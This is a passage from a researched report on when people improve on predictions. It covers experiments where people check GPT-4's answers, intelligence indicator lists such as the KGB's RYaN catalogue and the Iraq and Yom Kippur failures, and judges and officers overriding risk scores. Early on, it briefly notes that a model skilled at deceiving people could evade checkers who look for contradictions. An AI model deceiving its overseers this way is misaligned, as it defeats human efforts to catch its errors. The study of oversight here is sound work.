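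People gave the right answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so people didn't have to catch a mistake. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other, or one that is good at deceiving people.

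Participants in the second experiment had more time and could check facts. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they gave their initial view, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

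The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions judged only about 40% of them likely to help a non-expert's research.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. This happened even in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, GPT-4 might describe a legal rule correctly but apply it to the wrong facts, and someone who looked up the rule would find support for it.

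Another possible explanation, besides confirmation bias, is that the easiest sources to find on hard questions may be misleading, so people who had never seen GPT-4's answer might have reached the same wrong conclusion. Ten other people researched the questions without any AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

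Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but these ten seem to have learned a great deal from research alone, since people's first guesses on such questions were only slightly better than chance. The 106 people who saw GPT-4's answer did the same kind of research but were no more accurate than GPT-4. They may have deferred to it, or used their research mainly to support it.

The two models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. Experts would probably catch more of a model's mistakes than these participants did, but a better model would make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes might be harder to find.

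### When a person and a model beat either alone

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference either way. People working with AI did worse by this measure in tasks where they made decisions, and better in tasks where they created content.

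Comparing people who use a model with the model alone is a demanding test. Participants in Recchia's first experiment were much more accurate with the model than without it, but less accurate than the model alone. An organisation that would otherwise rely on unaided people might still gain from giving them the model.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a. A checker corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share w of its right ones. Then

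accuracy of the pair = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

and the pair beats the model only if

c ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a)

If the model is right 75% of the time, the checker improves accuracy only if she is more than three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. Her decision to override the model is itself an indicator that the model is wrong, and the ratio of these two probabilities, c ÷ w, is its likelihood ratio. When the base rate of model errors is low, most overrides will be false alarms unless this ratio is high.

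In Recchia's first experiment, participants using the model got 71% of answers right, while the model alone got 75%. They corrected 72 of the 192 answers the model got wrong, or 37.5%, but to end up with 71% overall they must have been wrong on about 18% of the 576 it got right. The first rate is about 2.1 times the second, so they had some ability to tell good answers from bad. To do better than the model alone, they needed a ratio above 3, because the model had three right answers for every wrong one.

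Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the people, but usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate. Based on the formula, this may be because a less accurate model makes more mistakes to correct, and a person who is good at the task is probably better at recognising them.

People can also improve on a more accurate model's answers if they know things it doesn't. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people using a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that the successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model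 on the rest.

That strategy works only if people can tell what they know. Suppose someone is certain of the answers to 20% of the questions, and always right about them, while the model answers 75% of every kind of question correctly. Together they will score 80% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75). If the model improves to 95%, they will score 96%, and the person's contribution will shrink from five percentage points to one. It would shrink less if the person knew the answers to exactly the questions that the model gets wrong. An expert who has just interviewed a family may have such knowledge if the model's data are months old.

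When a harm is rare, a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to when to override its predictions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* explains that a model tends to favour the more common outcome when its training set contains few cases of the other. If 1% of companies commit fraud, a model could be right 99% of the time by calling every company honest. A checker therefore needs to know how often the model is right when it flags a company and how often it is right when it clears one.

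Suppose a model's flags had the same record as the indicator in the invented table of 10,000 cases, with 60 correct flags and 990 false alarms. An auditor would raise overall accuracy by dismissing every flag. She would also miss every fraud the model had caught. If missing a fraud is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, dismissing flags is worthwhile only when

c ÷ w > 100 × (60 ÷ 990) ≈ 6

where c is the share of false alarms she dismisses and w is the share of real frauds she dismisses. If she dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the frauds, her ratio would be 9 and her checking would help. If she dismissed 20% of the frauds, it would be 4.5, and the organisation would do better to investigate every flag.

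## Case histories from intelligence warning

Historians of intelligence warning can study experts whose mistakes could start a war or leave a country open to attack. Unlike experimenters, they do not control the evidence and often do not know the right answer. American intelligence agencies have used lists of warning signs since the late 1940s, and some of the records are now public.

### How warning staffs built their lists

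Cynthia Grabo was a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and spent most of that time on warning of attack. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is a shortened version of her classified textbook from the early 1970s. It dates the first indicator lists to about 1948, when American agencies tried to work out what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. In the 1950s, analysts and military commands wrote separate lists for places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait. The agencies later tried to replace these with a smaller number of official lists.

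The compilers started from logic and history, since any army has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and order them to attack. They added what they knew about the particular country's military habits and its actions in recent crises. The Soviet preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, led to several improvements. They also made the items specific, so "mobilization of manpower" might become a dozen separate signs.

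Grabo preferred to learn from crises that ended in war, because the preparations in those cases were certainly real. But she also needed to study crises that passed without war, to see how often the same preparations occur without an attack.

The indicator lists were supposed to help people in the field know what to look for and help analysts see what they were missing. In practice, Grabo writes, field officers kept the lists in a safe and needed more specific instructions when something happened. She thought the greatest benefit might come from writing a list, because doing so made analysts think through an enemy's preparations step by step.

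She wrote that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning." Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the items on a long list, and intelligence services detect only some of those. As with the mostly empty fraud form, an absent sign may therefore be little reason for reassurance. The timing of preparations is also an unreliable guide to when an attack will come. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

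Grabo's preferred tool was a chronology of everything unusual, ordered by when each event happened instead of when the report arrived. Critics said that this made unrelated events look connected, a form of pattern-seeking. She replied that after a crisis, people nearly always decide that more of the information was relevant than they had thought. This is a weak defence because hindsight could lead people to that conclusion even if the information was irrelevant, and because it leaves out the chronologies that no crisis followed. Her maxim that "all crises are made up of anomalies" could be true even if anomalies were just as common in quiet months.

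Users of a list are prone to omission neglect, but its compilers have a harder problem, because they can't list the signs of an event that nobody expects. The CIA staff memo *Indication and Warning* (1982) makes this point and describes a related weakness. There were ample indicators before Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship Mayaguez in 1975, but the warning analysts each covered too many countries and subjects to recognise them. Specialists who might have recognised them got involved too late.

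### The 292 signs of Project RYaN

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet intelligence and security service, the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a project to detect an attack in advance. They called it RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

Much of what historians know about the project comes from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which took part in it. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces 233 pages of these documents in translation. It describes a catalogue of 292 indicators, which Schaefer attributes to the KGB and Fischer calls East Germany's own version. In 1986, the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292, or 77%, but it is unclear what they meant by "cover".

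The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) groups the signs into political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic ones. Many are things that an officer could see from the street or read in a newspaper. Here are five of them, each with an invented innocent cause:

| Sign in the KGB's catalogue | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
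| Unusually many official cars parked at the White House | A crisis in some other part of the world |
| Officials suddenly leaving receptions at the same time | An important vote in Congress |
| Former presidents arriving in Washington | A state funeral |
| Soldiers losing their leave | A training exercise |
| A sharp increase in anti-Soviet propaganda | Anger at something the Soviet Union did |

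In February 1983, the KGB ordered its London station to check how much blood was in blood banks and to watch the heads of churches and banks. Fischer notes that some signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc would prepare for war. He suggests that the KGB was reusing lessons from Hitler's 1941 invasion.

Nobody could measure how often these signs preceded a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power, because there had never been one. But the KGB could have counted how often they appeared in ordinary months. If each of the 226 signs the East Germans covered appeared in 5% of ordinary months, officers would see an average of about 11 in an ordinary month. Fischer writes that the two services don't seem to have ranked or weighted the signs, and that the documents don't show how many would have counted as a warning.

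### A computer model of Soviet weakness

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a KGB computer model that compared the Soviet Union's economic, military and political power with that of the United States. The model used about 40,000 weighted elements and fixed the U.S. score at 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and critically weak at 40, and by 1984 its score was 45. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews for the review.

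The model shared the project's name, but it apparently measured the balance of power rather than signs such as parked cars. Its users assumed that the United States might attack if it became far stronger than the Soviet Union. A falling score was evidence of Soviet weakness, but it was evidence of a coming attack only if that assumption was right. Updating the model's 40,000 elements could make the score more precise without testing the assumption.

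The board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model because it looked scientific and almost all of them had trained as engineers. But the board acknowledged that nobody knew how much the model influenced their decisions.

### Reports written to order

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYaN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. This can be a good rule, since noting the signs that people looked for and didn't find helps to correct a record of alarms. However, in the same orders, headquarters made clear what it expected officers to find.

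Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described a "vicious circle" in which officers sent alarming information that they didn't believe, and headquarters became alarmed and demanded more. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board likewise reports that none of the London officers who concentrated on RYaN's political reporting thought an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong, yet the station had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow.

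The London officers in this account were responding to incentives. They weren't showing confirmation bias, because they didn't believe what their reports suggested, so training them to recognise their biases would not have helped. If they would have sent the same reports whether or not NATO was preparing an attack, the reports had a likelihood ratio of 1. Any confirmation bias was at headquarters, where readers may have treated reports they had asked for as independent evidence.

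Other evidence suggests the reports were more routine. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, recalled regular statements that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Monthly summaries survive from August 1986 to April 1989, and Jones describes the report on a NATO exercise in 1987 as nuanced. No summary from 1983 is available, so historians can't check whether reports from the tensest period were as alarming as Gordievsky said.

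Some people inside the project saw that its indicators could mislead them. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, raised the problem. Markus Wolf, his East German counterpart, wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. The monthly reports nevertheless continued into 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved.

### How near the danger came

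Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. Jones points out that the exercise and the larger ones around it would have produced several of the catalogue's signs, including troop flights from the United States, protective suits and new communication procedures. But the catalogue dates from 1984, so its compilers may have taken some signs from the exercise. Any sign that appears in every realistic rehearsal is also poor evidence of an attack, because it would appear whether or not an attack was planned.

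According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviet military responded to the exercise by putting its air forces in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, moving nuclear weapons to their units by helicopter, and stopping all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike, and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". It admitted that it was hard to gauge how much the exercise had worried Soviet leaders.

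*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that nuclear war was never close. It traces most of the evidence for a near miss to successive versions of Gordievsky's recollections, and says that RYaN was still a research and development project in November 1983. Soviet officials' memoirs don't mention the exercise, and treat the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous event of the period. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024), which also uses Stasi files, calls the idea that RYaN played a central role in the crisis "probably wrong". The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, rejects the claim that the war scare wasn't real.

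The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The Stasi files support Miles on RYaN, since the KGB created a special division for it only in 1984 and the East Germans began systematic work in 1985. A finished warning system therefore probably didn't set off a crisis in 1983. This doesn't explain the military alert, which could have happened without RYaN. Because an alert can be a precaution, it is better evidence that Soviet commanders were worried than that they nearly attacked.

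Their suspicion of an exercise wasn't irrational either. Miles notes that the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover when it sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

In two 1984 estimates, American analysts judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, and they dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. They had reason to suspect deception, because Moscow was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe. The board accused them of explaining away facts that didn't fit. But if Miles is right, the analysts' conclusion was broadly correct, even if they were too sure of it.

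The board's own method is also open to question. The board acknowledged that some of the odd Soviet behaviour had harmless explanations, but chose to treat the oddities as a pattern. That might have been good judgement, or the board might have seen a pattern that wasn't there. It is difficult to tell which without knowing how much odd behaviour there was in calmer years.

The board's main recommendation doesn't depend on who is right. The board wanted analysts to describe each plausible explanation, estimate its probability, and say how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, an analyst could have thought that Soviet fear was probably an act and still advised NATO to make its exercises less alarming, because wrongly dismissing that fear could have done so much harm.

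### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. A Senate committee reported on the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission in 2005.

RYaN's officers worked from signs chosen in advance, whereas much of the trouble in the Iraq assessment came from purchases that analysts had to interpret after finding them. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for ordinary artillery rockets, and the experts turned out to be right.

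The Senate committee found that analysts had started from the belief that Iraq had active weapons programmes, treated ambiguous evidence as proof, and played down contrary evidence. The belief was reasonable at first, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that its nuclear programme had been further along than the agencies had thought.

The error was to use the belief twice. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that Iraq has a weapons programme, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then learns of five purchases that Iraq would have made with or without a programme, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 80%. If her belief makes each purchase look twice as likely with a programme as without one, her odds become

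4 × 2⁵ = 128 to 1

or about 99%. The purchases seem to confirm her belief, but she has only counted it again.

The way the agencies gathered evidence made this worse. Analysts saw more suspicious truck traffic at supposed chemical weapons sites, but the presidential commission found that satellites had also been photographing the sites more often. The extra images would have shown more trucks even if traffic had not increased.

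Deception also played a part. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Saddam Hussein also left some doubt about whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran, according to the inspectors who worked in Iraq after the invasion. Even an unbiased analyst could have been fairly worried.

Both inquiries reported no evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgements. The commission added that the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism, and some Democrats on the Senate committee wrote that the committee's report understated the pressure. An analyst who knows that war is coming may avoid an unwelcome question without being told to. Interviews about explicit pressure could easily miss this.

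### The attack that looked like an exercise

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The day before, Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low, although it had seen Egyptian troops and bridging equipment gather near the Suez Canal, Syrian forces build up in the north, and the families of Soviet advisers hurriedly leave Egypt and Syria.

Grabo groups Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in 1973 with Korea in 1950 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 as cases where there were enough indications but too many people would not believe them. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed a theory that officers called "the concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. Good sources had supported the theory, but Egypt's president,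 Anwar Sadat, had since decided to fight a more limited war without those weapons.

Egypt had also announced an exercise, and it had held many before. This was a deliberate deception that made troop movements weaker evidence of an attack, so even an unbiased analyst should have been less alarmed by them. But an exercise did not explain why Soviet families would leave. A junior Israeli officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior held the report back.

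Analysts can explain away a set of signs by finding a separate excuse for each. If five signs each have an innocent explanation that is 70% likely to be true, and the explanations are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 17% (0.7⁵). A single explanation that covers all the signs would deserve more trust, which is why a sign that didn't fit the exercise mattered so much.

Incentives also discouraged warning. In the spring of 1973, Israel prepared for an attack at great expense, and none came. The head of military intelligence had said war was unlikely and looked right, and another costly false alarm would have been hard to defend. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reports that many writers on intelligence consider warning too early as harmful as warning too late, because leaders stop listening.

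### What studies of failure leave out

Governments hold inquiries into disasters but rarely into periods when nothing went wrong. In 1983, a panel set up by the CIA's director studied intelligence estimates that had failed. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the panel found that these estimates shared faults, including tendencies to predict that trends would continue and to forecast a single outcome. To know whether these faults caused the failures, the panel would also need to know how common they were in estimates that succeeded.

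In a hypothetical set of 1,000 estimates, analysts keep their existing view in 900 and are wrong in 18 of those (2%). They drop it in the other 100 and are wrong in five (5%). An inquiry into the 23 failures would find that analysts had kept their view in 78% of them and might advise more flexibility, even though analysts were wrong less often when they kept their view.

Expecting things to stay the same probably has a good record. Grabo estimates that conditions are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an agency with no information could report that nothing is happening and usually be right. But its few mistakes can be disastrous. Case histories show how bad those mistakes are, but not how many false alarms it would take to prevent them.

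Successes need the same treatment. Grabo says that analysts used indicators to forecast both the North Korean attack in 1950 and China's entry into the war, and that hardly anyone believed them. A fair record would also include the attacks they forecast that never came. It would credit them for calming scares, which she says experienced warning analysts often did. Some apparent false alarms would be hard to classify, because an enemy may call off an attack after seeing that its target is ready.

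Inquiries can also blame bias for a missed warning when analysts had little evidence of what was coming. When East Germany closed the border inside Berlin in August 1961, Western agencies had good sources in the city and had studied the signs carefully. By Grabo's account, the signs suggested that East Germany would instead close the border between Berlin and the surrounding East German territory. She also warns that later reviews often present facts as if analysts had them at the time, sometimes because an agency wants to impress the people who set its budget.

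Case histories are better at showing how an error can happen than how often it does. The RYaN documents establish that headquarters demanded regular reports, and the Iraq inquiries could trace how analysts interpreted particular purchases. One well-documented case is enough to show that an error is possible, but estimating how common it is also requires a record of ordinary judgements.

Grabo urged warning offices to keep their files on old crises. She writes that for ten years hardly anyone wanted the studies of how the Soviet Union had reacted to the Hungarian revolt, until they were suddenly in demand in the summer of 1968. If the offices had kept equally careful files on months without a crisis, later analysts could have counted how often the same signs appeared without a crisis following.

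## Field records of professionals using risk scores

Courts, prisons and child protection agencies keep routine records that warning offices mostly lacked. For thousands of people, these records include a risk score, a professional's decision, and often what the person scored did next. Researchers can use them to check whether professionals predict better than a formula, and whether they improve on the formula when they overrule it.

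### Experts against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison between clinicians and simple statistical rules famous with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which both had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or reoffending. In nearly all of them, the rules did as well as the clinicians or better.

In 2000, Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and experts with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, the formulas clearly outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly did worse in 6% to 16%. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for formulas in the most rigorous studies.

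These are modest advantages, and many of the comparisons were close to a tie. When the two tie, the formula is preferable because it costs much less than an expert's time. Meehl and Grove attributed the experts' occasional wins partly to luck and partly to information the formula didn't have.

The older evidence on crime is weaker than its reputation suggests. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined nine systematic reviews in 2021 and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many of the studies had no record of what an expert predicted, so the researchers used a legal or administrative decision in its place. Such decisions are a poor substitute because a parole board may refuse to release someone it considers safe if he has served too little of his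 sentence.

Viljoen and Goossens published a meta-analysis in 2025 that included only studies directly comparing risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, the tools were significantly better at predicting violent, sexual and general reoffending. The result held in different populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies.

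A risk tool can be more accurate than unaided judgement and still be wrong about most of the people it rates as high risk. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, only 41% of the people whom violence risk tools rated as high risk went on to commit violence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. Actuarial scales and structured professional judgement did about equally well. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* points out that an excess of false alarms discredited clinicians' predictions in the 1970s and 1980s, so simply calling modern tools more accurate is too optimistic. The 41% would also be lower in a group where violence was rarer.

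### Tools for predicting extremist violence

Terrorist attacks are much rarer than ordinary violence, and there is much less evidence for tools meant to predict them. The Campbell Collaboration's systematic review *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, December 2025) found only 20 eligible studies, with 1,106 participants in all. It covers six tools, of which five use structured professional judgement and one is an actuarial scale.

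None of the studies was prospective: no one assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. The best-looking result was for the TRAP-18, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with the outcome. But the outcome was already known when the ratings were made, and most of the information came from public sources such as news reports and biographies. A rater who knows that a man carried out an attack can easily see a dangerous fixation in what would otherwise look like a grudge. Reporters also investigate the lives of attackers much more thoroughly than those of other people. The results varied widely between studies too, so 0.62 is a poor guide to how well the tool would work on people whose future is unknown.

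The reviewers also looked at whether two assessors using the same tool agree. The usual measure is kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In research settings, kappas ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. Only two studies measured agreement among practitioners in the field, and in one of them the range was 0.47 to 0.80. If two assessors each mark half of all the factors as present, they would agree on half of them by chance. A kappa of 0.93 then means that they agree on 96.5% of the factors. A kappa of 0.47 means that they agree on 73.5%, so they differ on roughly one factor in four before either has formed an overall opinion.

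Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet recommend one of these tools over another, and that the tools shouldn't be the only basis for an important security decision. They still consider the tools useful checklists. Their search ended in December 2021, so it would have missed any prospective study published later.

### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes override the formula. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, it would be foolish to stick to 90%.

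The equation doesn't include broken legs because too few professors break one on the night of a film for anyone to estimate how much weight a broken leg should get. A person doesn't need that data, because a broken leg is an obvious reason to stay at home. The same problem occurs in corrections, where a scale based on age and criminal record that rates a burglar as high risk will still do so after a stroke has paralysed him.

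There is a good case for letting experts override a formula when they find a rare fact with a strong, well-understood effect on the outcome. But experts think they have found such a fact too often. Almost every case file contains something unusual, and most unusual details don't change the odds much.

Relatively few unfounded overrides can cancel the gain from justified ones. Suppose that 20 people out of 1,000 have a "broken leg", a fact in their file that makes a scale's yes-or-no prediction wrong, and that the scale is right about 70% of the other 980. An assessor who overrides just those 20 predictions gets 20 more right. If she also overrides 134 others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, she corrects about 40 of them but makes about 94 correct predictions wrong, a net loss of 54. Overall, she gets about 34 fewer predictions right than the scale alone, even though she caught every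 real exception. About 50 unfounded overrides would have been enough to cancel her gain.

### Which way assessors move the score

The 154 overrides in that example match the rate in a real system. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers a scale Ontario uses to rate offenders' needs and risk of reoffending. Assessors overrode the scale in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of their overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the scale alone.

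Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied a related scale, the LS/CMI. Without overrides, the scale predicted sex offenders' new offences fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 for any offence and 0.74 for a sexual offence (guessing would give 0.5). Assessors again raised risk levels much more often than they lowered them. The overrides made predictions worse, particularly for sex offenders, whose risk levels they raised too far. Assessors were also influenced by characteristics unrelated to risk. During the study, 3.73% of the sex offenders committed another sexual offence and 44.1% committed an offence of any kind.

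The results for young offenders are similar. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, 2022) cites several studies in which overrides reduced a scale's predictive value, including *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018).

Caution is enough to explain the direction of the overrides, because an assessor may face an inquiry if a client rated low-risk commits a terrible crime, while one whose high-risk client stays out of trouble hears nothing about it. But caution applied evenly would have little effect on the AUC, which depends only on how the scale ranks people. If assessors had moved everyone up one level, the ranking would have changed only by merging the top two levels. To lower the AUC much, assessors have to move people who don't reoffend above people who do.

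### When the override changes the outcome

Judging overrides this way is flawed because a higher risk level usually brings closer supervision. If the supervision prevents the person from reoffending, the override is recorded as a false alarm.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines parole records from Georgia, where a risk score from 1 to 10 corresponds to one of three recommended levels of supervision. It focuses on 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to a cut-off between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 of them and more lenient supervision for 941. Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the parolees whose officers followed the recommendation, 55% of those supervised more strictly than recommended and 63% of those supervised more leniently.

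The raw figures are weak evidence of the overrides' effect, because the groups differed. The parolees with stricter supervision had more convictions for violence but fewer arrests for drugs, for example, and might have been less likely to be arrested again anyway. Assamidanov and Powell therefore used the assignment of parolees to officers, which they treat as random, to estimate the effect of an override. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones had no significant effect.

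They suggest that officers notice risks the algorithm misses. The result doesn't establish this, because closer supervision might have reduced arrests by just as much if the officers had chosen parolees at random. Testing the officers' judgement would require a comparison with parolees randomly assigned to extra supervision.

Even so, the Georgia result suggests that override studies may make officers' decisions look less accurate than they were. If supervision accounted for the whole gap between 62% and 55%, every 100 stricter overrides would prevent about seven people from being arrested again, and those seven would count as officers' errors in a study of predictive accuracy. This could explain some of the apparent loss of accuracy from overrides in Ontario and elsewhere, but it doesn't justify basing overrides on characteristics unrelated to risk.

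### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can find out whether he would have missed his court date or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. The "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and it exists only for people who received a particular decision, such as release. Einhorn and Hogarth's university panel had the same problem with the applicants it rejected.

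The problem makes it surprisingly hard to say whether a judge beats an algorithm. Suppose that a judge and an algorithm each pick 800 of the same 1,000 defendants for release:

| Defendants | Number | Later misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 700 | 105 |
| Only the judge would release | 100 | 25 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Both would detain | 100 | Unknown |

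The judge's misconduct rate is 130 out of 800, or about 16%. The algorithm's rate depends on how many of the 100 people the judge detained but the algorithm would have released would have misbehaved. It would be 13% if none of them did and 26% if all of them did, so the judge's records can't show whether she did better or worse than the algorithm.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges with an algorithm on real bail decisions, but some outcomes were missing. Under best-case and worst-case assumptions about those outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

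The study used the other judges' decisions to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm, so nobody had to follow the algorithm. The court's rota assigns cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. The estimate uses only defendants whose scores are low enough for the algorithm to release. If judges who release 80% of this group see 12% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 14%, then extending the line suggests that 16% would misbehave if all of them were released.

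Extrapolation requires judges who release nearly everyone in the group, because otherwise the line must extend far beyond the data. It fails completely if all the experts agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, note that the usual statistical corrections assume every kind of case has some chance of producing an outcome. If no hotline worker ever sends an investigator after a certain kind of call, there are no outcomes to extrapolate from.

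### Which judges add accuracy

Angelova and colleagues analyzed 37,855 cases involving 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and overrode 12% of its recommendations to release.

A judge may override the algorithm simply because she prefers to release more or fewer people than its designers did. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would match its misconduct rate, however strict or lenient she was, so any difference has to come from which defendants she released.

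On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

The better judges had similar demographics, politics and experience to the rest, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, with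 no detectable reduction in misconduct.

The ten per cent amounts to about six of the 62 judges, and the estimates for individuals are too noisy to identify them reliably. The judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants properly might learn things that improve their decisions, but what they hear might also mislead them.

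### Why a judge departs from the score

The bail study could treat preventing misconduct as the only goal because the law there tells judges to consider nothing else, but sentencing has other goals too. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores, but found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. The paper's 2019 version reports that judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk of reoffending, and seemed to use the scores less over time.

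A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may know that he is likely to reoffend. She may think that he is less to blame than an older man, or that prison would do him more harm. If so, she is overriding the score without misjudging his risk, and a more accurate score wouldn't change her mind.

Incentives also affect whether professionals follow risk scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges went back to normal soon after the vote, so the shift presumably didn't come from learning something new about risk.

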